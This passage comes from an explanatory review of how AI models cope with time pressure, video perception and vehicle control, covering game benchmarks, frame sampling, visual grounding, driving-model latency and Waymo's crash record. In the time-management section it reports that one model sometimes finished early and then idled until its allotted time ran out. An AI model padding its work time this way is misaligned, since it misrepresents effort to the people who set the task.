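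Trying things out seems essential. After one round, the full method scored 19.35. When the teacher wrote instructions from the records of failure alone, the score was 13.08, slightly below Jev's starting score. Adding only the teacher's experiments gave 14.14, and adding only Jev's trial runs gave 13.07. The amount of practice differed between versions, so the full method may have scored higher partly because it included more practice.

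Ten tasks per game is also a small sample. In Temple, the instructions from the first round raised the validation score from 3.65 to 47.04 but raised the test score only from 10.86 to 24.90.

Pan and colleagues then gave Jev's instructions unchanged to three other models. StartLux 4B's average score rose from 12.22 to 25.05, mostly because its Temple score rose from 2.04 to 64.51. Its average over the other five games rose from about 14 to 17. StartLux 27B's average rose from 16.62 to 20.43, but its score fell from 33.12 to 24.08 in Tetris and from 37.16 to 35.27 in Temple. It had started far ahead of Jev in both games, so rules written to correct Jev's mistakes may have interfered with its better play. The average score of MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a conventional language model, rose only from 5.95 to 7.30.

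The scores remain low. With the games paused, Jev had scored 28.3 on the same tasks using its original instructions, and its teacher had scored 43.9. Jev's judgement is probably part of the problem, since it also does poorly without time pressure. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested an earlier version of Jev on tasks that require a series of decisions. That version completed 42% of 90 text adventure games and 35% of a set of simulated household tasks. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice with holes in it, it almost never moved away from the goal to get around a hole. Even when a written rule warns a model about a known trap, the model still has to recognise the trap and find a way round it.

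TORSI also needs a world it can rewind. An engineer could let the teacher flood a simulated tank repeatedly, but not a real one. Each set of instructions covers a single type of game, and Pan and colleagues didn't test whether any set helps in an unfamiliar game.

### Choosing how long to think

Schneider and colleagues' model learned from the consequences of being late when it should act. A more direct approach is to tell a model how much time it has and let it plan its reasoning to fit. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a time limit and a timer they could check while reasoning.

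The limit was three quarters of the time the problem normally took. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek V3.2 checked the timer every time but finished only a third within the limit, because it couldn't shorten its reasoning enough.

Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on examples of solutions written to a time limit, which raised the share of AIME problems it finished on time from 30.0% to 46.7%. Adding reinforcement learning that gave no reward for late answers raised that share to 53.3%. Over the two stages, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 33.3%. When they instead followed the examples with ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignores time, the on-time share fell to 33.3%. This supports Schneider and colleagues' argument that ordinary training is partly responsible for bad timing.

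However, the reward isn't quite right for a controller. A correct answer earns more if the model uses more of its allotted time. This is sensible in an exam, but it could teach a model to leave a valve shut longer than necessary.

The right amount of thinking also depends on how quickly the environment responds. Ma and colleagues varied the delay after each action in text adventure games. With no delay and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion one in the game *Detective* because it could try more actions. With a delay of about 50 seconds per action, both models could make only a few attempts, and the larger one did best in all four games.

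Larger and newer models differ greatly in how well they manage their time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 4%. Given sixteen times longer for the same task, Astra worked about twelve times longer and Fable about twice as long. The gap between Astra and Fable persisted when the experimenters swapped the two models' harnesses, so most of it comes from the models.

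The agents could check a clock, but they didn't always do so in time. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a hard question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after fifteen. Astra's timing was much better, though in 14 of 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined, it appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up. Working for an hour on request is also a different skill from answering before a tank overflows. Even Astra usually ran over on the shortest requests, typically by about 15%.

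Some developers build models that switch automatically between answering at once and reasoning first. *SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, includes one such model, StartLux Auto.

### Faster generation

A model that writes tokens faster can reason for longer before the same deadline. In May 2026, Hong reported for DigitalToday that the chip company Cerebras was running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens per second. At that rate, 600 tokens take 0.6 seconds, compared with more than nine seconds at 64 tokens per second. The model could write about 650 tokens between moves in Pan and colleagues' Snake game. Schneider and colleagues' small model won 95% of its unseen Frogger games with 400 tokens per update, so this speed could make a considerable difference.

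The comparison leaves out the time it takes to read the context and send the answer over a network. Long reasoning is also still slow, since 8,000 tokens would take about eight seconds.

Other systems are fast partly because they use a smaller or less precise model. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which runs on Cerebras hardware, is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. He also describes a chip with a Llama model built into it, which stores each of the model's numbers in 3 or 6 bits. He presumes that putting a new model on such a chip takes a long time, which would make it hard to correct a fault quickly.

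Decision models, which write no text, are also faster but less capable. In *SO-Arena*, every open decision model answered within 0.3 seconds on a single graphics chip, tens of times faster than GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But both GPT-6 models scored higher overall than all of them, and the best decision models trailed Luna by about ten points.

Speeding up a conventional language model hasn't yet been enough to match the best decision models. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed took 1.6 seconds on average in Pan and colleagues' games, about a twelfth of GPT-6.1-sol's time, but it scored 5.95, and six of the ten decision models scored higher. Pan and colleagues report paused scores only for GPT-6.1-sol and Jev, so it isn't clear how much of MiMo's weakness came from the remaining delay and how much from poor choices.

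## Perception: whether vision-language models use what they see

Pan and colleagues presented their games to the models as text, but a system that drives a car or monitors a real water tank usually depends on a camera. The decisive moment may fall between the images the model receives. Even when an image shows that moment, the model may answer from patterns learned in training instead of using the image.

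### How video reaches a model

A camera may record 30 frames per second, but the harness usually passes only one or two of them to the model. The model's vision encoder cuts each frame into small patches and turns them into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers describing the picture. The model reads these tokens together with the text of its instructions and the question.

If the harness takes f frames per second, an event that lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment appears in at least one frame with probability

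p = min(1, f × d)

At one frame per second, a warning light that flashes for 0.3 seconds appears in a frame about 30% of the time. At four frames per second the flash always appears, but 80% of the time it appears in only one frame. One frame is enough to show that a light came on, but not which way a pedestrian is moving. Slow sampling also adds to action age, because at one frame per second an event that begins just after a frame stays invisible for almost a second, however fast the model is.

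*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions that depend on brief events, such as an object falling or a ball changing direction. The researchers timed 609 of these events, and 87.7% lasted a second or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly when given one frame of video per second, 38.3% at five frames per second and 36.6% at sixteen. People answered 84% of a sample of the questions correctly.

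More frames also mean more tokens, which take time to process and fill up the context. *LabInstruct* (2026), which uses models to grade videos of laboratory procedures, settled on four frames per second because eight would have added cost and delay. A higher frame rate also shortens the stretch of video a model can hold in memory. In an example from *FastBench* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a budget of 120 high-definition frames covers the last 60 seconds at two frames per second, but only the last 4 seconds at thirty.

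Hu and colleagues had a model draft thousands of questions about fast events in sport, traffic and other settings. They kept 306 that passed human checks and need more than two frames per second to answer. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32.9% at two frames per second, 44.6% at 24 and 42.1% at 30. The drop at 30 came mostly from questions about earlier events, whose frames had already left the context.

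A harness could sample frames slowly and speed up when something happens, but a person or program has to notice the right moment. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50.7% with sparse sampling, 52.2% when Hu and colleagues let it ask for more frames, and 57.5% when they supplied thirty frames per second at the moments that human annotators had marked. Better timing would therefore help, but the model still got over 40% of the questions wrong when it was given the right frames.

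Liu and colleagues found the same problem in several open models. Human reviewers judged that eight frames per second provided enough evidence to answer at least 278 of 300 questions. The models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly, so missing frames can't explain most of their errors.

A model can also score higher without having seen more. In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to count a ball's bounces off the walls and list when each one happened. Going from one to four frames per second raised the share of correct counts from 19.6% to 29.3%. But the score for how well the listed times matched the real ones, which penalises both missed and invented bounces, fell from 36.6% to 3.7%. Most of the correct counts came with times that didn't fit the video.

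### Right answers without a picture

An answer is visually grounded if it depends on what the image shows. One way to test this is to remove the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) did this using DriveBench, a collection of 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about driving. The study tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, motion blur or camera failure, and no image.

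The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what other road users are doing.

| | Clean image (%) | No image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o did as well without the image as with it. A typical question asks whether the object at a given position in the front camera's view is going ahead, turning left or turning right. An object near the middle of that view is probably a vehicle on the road ahead, and most of those are going straight, so a model can guess the answer from the position without seeing the image. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed.

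Three of the models did much worse without images. Two of them scored below 33%, the score expected from random guessing among three options, perhaps because they sometimes declined to answer. In a vehicle, declining would be better than guessing, even though it lowers the score.

Ordinary scoring had hidden the problem. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next move, so a model could score 78.6% by always giving that answer. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench. Open-ended answers are harder to score. One common method counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which rewards familiar phrasing. DriveLM, a model trained on the same kind of data, led by a wide margin on that measure but trailed GPT-4o when another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, graded the content. GPT-3.5 Turbo had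 no access to the images, and it gave GPT-4o's answers about vehicle behaviour 45.4 points when GPT-4o had images and 50.0 when it didn't.

Damaged images had equally little effect on the models. On perception questions, damage lowered people's average grade from 47.7 to 38.3, but GPT-4o's only from 35.4 to 35.3. A conventional robustness test would have rated GPT-4o as more robust than a human driver. When the question mentioned the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 14 points, and some models replied that they couldn't tell what the object was doing. The models could take damage into account, but they rarely did unless the question mentioned it.

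*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains how training can produce this behaviour. Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the answers in its training data. If L₀ is the lowest loss a model can reach while ignoring the images, and L* is the lowest it can reach while using them, then

L₀ − L* = β

where β is the information that the image adds once the model has read the question. If most answers are predictable from the question, β is small, and the model gains little by learning to look.

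### Shuffled options and the next few seconds

A model that works out its answer from an image should give the same answer when the options are reordered. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FutureVQA, a set of about 2,700 human-written questions about driving videos. The options were shuffled each round, and a model got credit only if it picked the right one every time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.2% in a single round to 66.1% under this rule, and the open model CogVLM's fell from 53.1% to 29.3%.

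Chang and colleagues attribute most of the drop to guessing, and GPT-4o's scores are consistent with that. A model that reliably answered 68% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest would score 76% in one round and 68% if it had to be right in all four, close to the measured figures. A single-round accuracy of 76% can therefore include guesses on almost a third of the questions.

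They also showed models five seconds of video, at one frame per second, and asked about the scene up to 12 seconds later. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.1% for one second ahead, 41.1% for four and 31.6% for twelve. Some decline is unavoidable because nobody can predict traffic exactly. But LLaVA-Video, which was worse than GPT-4o at describing the present, scored 43.4% at 12 seconds, so GPT-4o failed to predict some things that a model could predict from the video.

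Any controller with a delay needs predictions like these to choose actions that will still fit the scene when they take effect. Chang and colleagues improved their model by training it to use earlier frames to predict its own descriptions of later ones. Its accuracy at 12 seconds rose from 38.1% to 43.6%, while its accuracy at one second barely changed. The method also has the model describe each intermediate second in turn before answering, which takes time.

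### From seeing to deciding

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark originally called AutoDriDM, separately tests whether models can recognise what is in a driving scene and whether they can choose the right response. Its 6,650 questions about still images from a front camera cover objects, the wider scene and the driving decision.

GPT-4.1 had the highest average score. It identified the object that mattered most for the decision 67.5% of the time and judged weather and lighting correctly 92.5% of the time, but it scored only 46.4% on special conditions such as roadworks or an accident. It chose the best action in 57.0% of cases and correctly judged whether a proposed action was safe in 51.9%.

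Better perception didn't reliably lead to better decisions. In two Qwen models, the correlations between scores on different tasks were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The larger Qwen model was more stable, but its correlations were still weak. Improving a model's object recognition therefore may not improve its driving decisions.

Tang and colleagues also collected 60 pairs of scenes that look almost alike but call for different decisions. If a model is right on half of the single images and its errors on the two images in a pair are unrelated, it should get both right in a quarter of the pairs. Almost every model did worse than this kind of calculation predicts, though the shortfall was statistically clear only for some small models. One likely reason is that the models responded to what the two images had in common and missed the detail that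 changed the right decision.

Leading models did somewhat better on decisions in high-risk scenes than across the full set, possibly because danger makes the right action more obvious. The benchmark uses no video, so it doesn't test whether a model would notice danger developing.

### Newer models and models trained for driving

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old by late 2026, but newer models also answer questions without images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six widely used benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess, so tests that tell a model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer blind.

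These results are stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against the models. A model that can guess an answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. Liu and colleagues wrote questions that are harder to guess, and when they removed only the frames that showed the decisive event, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 30.7% to 15.7%, so the model did use what it saw, though not very well.

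Changing an image shows more reliably than removing it whether the image controls a model's choice. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated road seen from above and then its mirror image. A model that had chosen left for the first image should choose right for the second. The best of six small open models switched correctly only 13.4% of the time. A conventional program given the same pictures always switched correctly and measured the distance to the car ahead to within 9 centimetres on average, so the pictures contained the information the models needed.

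Several of these models nevertheless seemed to drive well. Qwen3.5-9B crashed in one of twelve episodes, but it chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions. A low crash rate in the simulator is not evidence that a model can see, because in a separate test a program that always chose "slow" crashed 3.1% of the time, while a simple controller that knew every vehicle's true position crashed 37.5% of the time.

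The same models were much more useful for a narrower job. De Curtò and colleagues left steering to the conventional program and had two of the models judge whether the car ahead was dangerously close. Each model judged both the original picture and a mirrored copy, and the system raised an alarm if at least two of the four answers were yes. On 272 new images, this caught 95.8% of the dangerous cases and cleared 95.0% of the safe ones.

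Training a model for driving doesn't guarantee that it uses what it sees either. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the camera image from Impromptu-VLA, a small driving model that also receives the car's own recent motion as text. In an open-loop test, its average path error grew by only 7.1%, from 31.1 to 33.3 centimetres. In a closed-loop test of dangerous situations, its safety score fell by 14.6%. In one run with a stationary vehicle ahead, the model slowed down with the image but kept going without it.

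A car's recent motion predicts most of its next few seconds, so removing the camera barely changed the open-loop results. The closed-loop result is harder to interpret, because the model collided in 76.6% of scenarios even with its camera working. A very blurred image also lowered the safety score by 31.5%, more than removing the image did. This is one model with 3 billion parameters, and none of these grounding experiments covers GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. Their scores on ordinary image benchmarks couldn't show whether they use what they see, because those scores don't distinguish answers based on the image from guesses.

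### Plausible answers in a safety role

Suppose the feed from a camera over a water tank freezes, and the level is normal 99.9% of the time. A model that reports "normal" because the level usually is will be right 99.9% of the time but miss every overflow, which is what the camera was installed to detect. A test on typical days would not reveal these mistakes.

The wording of an answer may not reveal the problem either. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had never supplied, all the models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Nothing in the wording distinguished these descriptions from those of real images. A supervisor who reads the model's explanation could become more confident in an answer that has no evidence behind it.

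Gemini 3 Pro invented diagnoses for medical images that didn't exist, and these leaned towards serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore cause a false alarm or stop a real emergency from being treated as one.

A harness can catch some of these failures with simple checks that a frame has arrived, is recent and isn't blank. Engineers can also train a model to cope with a lost camera. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training that marks some camera views as missing and hides them from the model, so that it learns to act on the rest. Neither measure helps when the image is good but the model ignores it. Engineers have to test for that fault before deployment by changing the image and checking that the answer changes with it.

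## Driving: fitting a language model into a vehicle's control loop

A driving model can use its cameras well and still respond too late. At 108 km/h, a car travels three metres in a tenth of a second. Detailed timings of driving models, published by several research teams in 2026, show where the delay comes from, how much of it engineers can remove, and whether the car then drives better.

### Where the time goes

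*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5-10B, an open vision-language-action model (VLA) with 10 billion parameters. The model takes the last four frames from each of four cameras and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. Planning each path took 717 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card.

The vision encoder takes 87 milliseconds to turn the images into visual tokens. The language model then takes 165 milliseconds to read these tokens along with its text input. It stores its intermediate results so it doesn't have to reread everything for each token it writes. Next, it takes 272 milliseconds to write a short piece of reasoning about the car, nearby obstacles and the intended manoeuvre. Finally, a separate part of the model takes 193 milliseconds to refine a random path in eight steps.

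The reasoning is only about 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. It takes longer than any other stage, but a version without it would still need 445 milliseconds.

At 30 metres per second, the car travels 21.5 metres in the 717 milliseconds the model takes to produce a path. It can follow the previous path in the meantime, which works as long as the traffic moves as the model predicted. The delay matters when something unexpected happens, such as a child stepping into the road. If the cameras capture the child just as the model starts work on a new path, the car travels 21.5 metres before it can start to brake. If the child steps out a moment later, and the model finishes one path before starting the next, the car travels up to 43 metres before it has a path that takes the child into account and starts to brake.

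### How FlashDrive saves time

Li, Liang and colleagues found a different source of waste in each stage. The table shows the original times, the times after changes that only affect how the software runs, and the times with every speed-up.

| Stage | Original (ms) | After software changes (ms) | With all speed-ups (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 87 | 41 | 12 |
| Reading the context | 165 | 188 | 47 |
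| Writing the reasoning | 272 | 171 | 45 |
| Computing the path | 193 | 114 | 47 |
| Total | 717 | 513 | 151 |
| Distance at 30 m/s | 21.5 m | 15.4 m | 4.5 m |

The software changes are meant to reduce the graphics chip's idle time. Each path requires hundreds of small operations, and the chip often has to wait for the main processor to send the next one. Li, Liang and colleagues recorded the whole sequence so that the chip could replay it on a single instruction, and merged some of the operations. Reading the context took slightly longer, which they attributed to normal variation between measurements.

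The largest further speedup comes from not reprocessing the same images. At each step the model uses four frames per camera, three of which it already processed in the previous step. FlashDrive encodes only the new frame and reuses the stored results for the others, which cuts encoding and reading from 229 to 72 milliseconds. But the stored results were computed in a slightly different context, and reusing them increased the error in the planned path by about 0.3 metres. Retraining only the part of the model that computes the path removed almost all of the added error.

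To speed up the reasoning, a small draft model predicts eight tokens at once and the large model checks them together. The large model accepts 5.6 of them on average, so it needs far fewer passes than it would writing each token itself. The predictions are good because driving descriptions are short and follow a template. Descriptions of unusual scenes would probably be harder to predict, so the model may be slower when its reasoning is most useful.

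The eight steps that refine the path also differ in how much they change it. The early steps settle the lane or turn, and the last ones fit the path to the road and to what a car can physically do. The middle steps change little, so FlashDrive reuses an earlier result for four of the eight. Storing the language model's numbers with fewer bits then cuts the total time from 176 to 151 milliseconds.

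These shortcuts had little effect on accuracy. In an open-loop test, the average distance between the planned path and the one the car took fell from 1.71 to 1.57 metres. When the model proposed six paths and only the best one counted, the error rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres.

In a closed-loop simulation of 100 driving clips, the collision rate fell from 19% to 15% and the rate of leaving the road fell from 41% to 32%. With so few clips, these differences could be due to chance. The simulator also seems to have waited for the model, since Li, Liang and colleagues present the time saved in simulation as a way to run more tests on the same computers. If so, delay didn't cause the faster version's remaining collisions.

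The 151-millisecond time also depends on a powerful workstation card. On Jetson Thor, a computer designed for machines such as robots and vehicles, the original model took 3.77 seconds and FlashDrive took 0.94 seconds. The car would travel 28 metres in those 0.94 seconds. Li, Liang and colleagues note that real driving systems usually need several candidate paths to choose from. Even with FlashDrive, producing six paths on Jetson Thor took 1.52 seconds.

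### A slow model for context and a fast network for steering

Engineers can also run the large model less often and let a smaller network steer. LMDrive, an earlier driving agent with a 7-billion-parameter language model, reprocesses its whole visual history at every step. With 40 frames of history, this takes 89 milliseconds, but the driving simulator CARLA advances every 50 milliseconds. LMDrive therefore computes a new command every second tick and repeats the last one in between.

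*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses LMDrive's language model without retraining it. Every 200 milliseconds, the model reads one new frame, compressed into four tokens, and adds the results to a stored summary of its instructions and the scene so far. Every 50 milliseconds, a much smaller network, with 337 million parameters, reads this summary and the newest frame and plots five points for the car to steer through. Because the small network reads the large model's internal numbers, the large model doesn't have to write anything, unlike the slow model in AgileThinker, whose words the quick model reads.

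The summary can be up to 150 milliseconds out of date. During training, Li, Gong and colleagues left a random number of recent frames out of the summary so that the small network would learn to rely on the newest image for recent changes. Even when the summary was current, this reduced the average error in the plotted points from 3.7 to 3.1 centimetres.

The new system's models take 32 milliseconds per tick, however long the car has been driving. LMDrive's time grows from 59 milliseconds with 10 frames of history to 169 with 100. With its other software included, the new system takes 58 milliseconds per step, 8 more than the 50-millisecond tick allows. The simulator paused until each step finished, but traffic on a real road would keep moving during the delay.

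Li, Gong and colleagues tested both systems on 32 short routes in a simulated town. They also ran the new system at LMDrive's slower rate, to separate the effect of the new network from that of fresher commands. CARLA's driving score is the share of a route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction.

| | LMDrive, 10 commands per second | New system, 10 per second | New system, 20 per second |
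|---|---|---|---|
| Route completed (%) | 37.0 | 82.1 | 94.0 |
| Penalty factor | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Driving score | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| Departures from the route per km | 25.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Timeouts per km | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.08 |

Route completion rose from 37.0 to 94.0, but the driving score rose only from 28.8 to 32.9. The new network accounts for the rise in driving score, because it scored about as well at the slower rate. Fresher commands mainly kept the car on its route and also cut red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre.

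Collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 per kilometre with LMDrive to 11.2 with the new system, or one every 89 metres. This is partly because LMDrive often strayed or stopped before it reached the traffic. But driving farther can't fully explain the rise, since the figures are per kilometre. Li, Gong and colleagues conclude that the new system drives through traffic it hasn't learned to handle. They had trained the small network on short clips from one town, with few busy junctions. A network that hasn't learned when to give way can make the same mistake even when its images are up to date.

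Errors that prompt steering can correct became rarer. Collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 10.3 to 2.2 per kilometre, and driving outside the lane fell from 7.9 to 1.1.

Longer routes made the weakness in traffic clearer. On eight routes of several kilometres each, in a town where the small network had not trained, the new system completed 85.4% of the distance. It committed so many infractions that its penalty factor fell to 0.04 and its driving score to 2.96. LMDrive scored higher, at 5.98, largely because it stood still, completing 12.7% of the distance.

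### Driving without writing

In *AUGUstus*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a driving model needs to write anything while it drives. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, to output a path and then an explanation that lists the important road users and where they are heading. The path comes first and can't depend on the explanation, so on the road the model outputs only the path. Learning to write explanations can still improve the paths, because the same network produces both.

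Ye and colleagues compared three versions of a driving model on NAVSIM, a benchmark scored out of 100. The version that never learned to explain its choices scored 89.2. The version that wrote an explanation before choosing a path scored 90.6 but took 4.6 seconds. The version that learned to write explanations but skipped them at run time also scored 90.6 and took 74 milliseconds. The improvement came from training on explanations, and writing them at run time added delay without raising the score.

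Generating a 166-token explanation takes about 4.5 seconds on a data-centre chip, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 135 metres. In a preliminary road test in Guangzhou, the model produced each path in 83 milliseconds, during which a car at that speed travels 2.5 metres. A network built from a language model can respond quickly if it outputs the path directly, at least when it is as small as this one.

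Reasoning before acting may still be useful in driving. NAVSIM judges a plan for the next four seconds, and the other road users don't react to it. Careful reasoning could also help in a few unusual scenes without noticeably changing the average score. The explanations mostly describe where things are and where they will go, so the experiment didn't test extended reasoning about what to do.

There is less evidence about how safely the model drives. On 1,000 kilometres of driving data from the car maker XPeng, two alternative designs did 15% and 18% worse on safety, but these are relative figures, not crash rates. After a crash, an investigator might also want the explanation that the model leaves out. The model can still write one on request, but that text will have played no part in choosing the path.

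### What a latency figure includes

*AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own fast-slow system with three other driving models that use language models. The distances in the last column assume a speed of 30 metres per second.

| System | Time per decision (ms) | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10,518 | 316 m |
| OpenEMMA | 7,683 | 230 m |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1,072 | 32 m |
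| SimLingo | 430 | 13 m |
| AutoMoT, running every part each time | 117 | 3.5 m |
| AutoMoT, reusing stored context | 37 | 1.1 m |

The comparison is approximate because Huang and colleagues took AutoVLA's figures from its own paper, which doesn't specify the GPU, and measured the rest on one type of GPU.

AutoMoT's 37-millisecond figure also excludes its language model. The network that plans the path reuses the language model's stored results, so Huang and colleagues count the language model's time as zero. Updating those results takes another 80 milliseconds. The car can therefore react within 37 milliseconds to something the planning network recognises in the latest image, but not to something only the language model could interpret. A more accurate version, which adds a step to refine the path, takes 63 milliseconds.

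Huang and colleagues tested whether old context did any harm. When the language model's information was a second old, the average path error rose only from 0.322 to 0.324 metres. But this was an open-loop test on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. In the same comparison, a small network that receives only the car's own motion, with no images, had an average error of 0.35 metres. Because a system can do nearly as well on this test without seeing the road, the result can't show whether seeing it a second late is dangerous.

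Closed-loop results are more informative, and they have improved quickly. *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, August 2025) found that driving VLMs successfully completed between 3% and 13% of simulated routes. On the related Bench2Drive benchmark, AutoMoT succeeded on 70% of routes, and its more accurate version succeeded on 74%. Some of the difference may come from the test set-up, because Zhang and colleagues used a second language model to translate each VLM's text into steering and braking.

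It is less clear how much the language model contributes. TransFuser++ has no language model, yet it succeeded on 67.3% of the Bench2Drive routes, the same as SimLingo, which has one. In the nuScenes test, AutoMoT's average error rose from 0.32 to 0.36 metres when a network of the same design, trained only on driving, replaced its language model. The language model's earlier training was therefore of some use, though the test is weak.

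High success rates also don't show that a system can keep up with traffic. Li, Gong and colleagues observe that publicly available driving agents of this kind either slow the simulator down or repeat old commands between decisions. SimLingo's score is therefore poor evidence that a car could drive safely with the model's 430-millisecond delay.

### How Waymo divides the work

Waymo's commercial driverless taxis combine a VLM with other components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes two networks that interpret the scene side by side. A sensor-fusion encoder handles rapid reactions. It locates the objects around the car by combining camera images with readings from radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare or complicated scenes from camera images.

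A third network, the world decoder, uses the outputs of the first two to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. A separate layer of software checks that path. The full-sized models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them, a process called distillation.

Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a system that only looks for free space might drive past it. The VLM can send a warning signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. This is a good use for a language model because the judgement depends on general knowledge, and a burning vehicle is often visible from far enough away to give the model some time to process the scene.

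Waymo has also tried using a VLM for the whole driving task, with a research model called EMMA that went directly from camera images to a planned path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that EMMA handled some complex scenes well but had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the publication that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

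Vision-language models (VLMs) can have long and unpredictable delays. They can also misplace objects, miss them or invent them, which is consistent with the DriveBench results, where GPT-4o answered questions about other road users as well without images as with them. A company also has to satisfy itself that its cars are safe and show that they meet automotive safety standards. This is easier when engineers can test each part separately, for example by checking whether the sensor-fusion encoder found every pedestrian in a scene.

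Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough. Developers disagree about the best design. Tesla and Wayve favour a single large network and expect it to outperform other designs as models and training data grow. Understanding AI suspects that the designs differ less than the companies suggest, since Wayve's system also contains a "safety expert" component.

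### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 (82%) fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. These figures include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

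According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. This implies that the cars had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The count of three could easily have been higher or lower by chance, but even nine crashes would have been a reduction of about 85%.

The company produced these figures itself, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*,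 cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. These are reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but the company's analysis and the institute's both found a large reduction.

This record shows that the broadest pessimism about language models in fast, dangerous work is out of date. Neural networks, including one trained using Gemini, can form part of a system that drives in ordinary traffic and has far fewer serious crashes than people do. A slow model can also be useful in a vehicle if the car doesn't have to wait for it.

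But the record doesn't show that a language model can drive safely by itself, because other components in Waymo's cars react to sudden hazards, measure distances and check the planned path. The design is also weak evidence for the pessimists' view. It shows what Waymo's engineers have found to work best so far, and a single network might do as well in future.

The crash figures cover the whole system, and some of the miles may predate the current design, so they can't show how much safety the VLM adds. To find out, Waymo would have to compare cars with and without it. Because the VLM is there mainly for rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire, that comparison would need either an enormous number of miles or a simulator that reproduces those scenes accurately.

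## State tracking: keeping an accurate record of a changing situation

A driving model receives new images several times a second, so if it misjudges where another car is, it may correct the mistake from the next image. But some facts never appear in an image or a sensor reading. A controller may have to work through a full log of past events to know whether a maintenance crew has left a valve disconnected, or which of several identical drums contains acid.

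Suppose a warehouse has five identical drums, A to E, and only A contains acid. A forklift driver logs four swaps.

| Event | Bay 1 | Bay 2 | Bay 3 | Bay 4 | Bay 5 |
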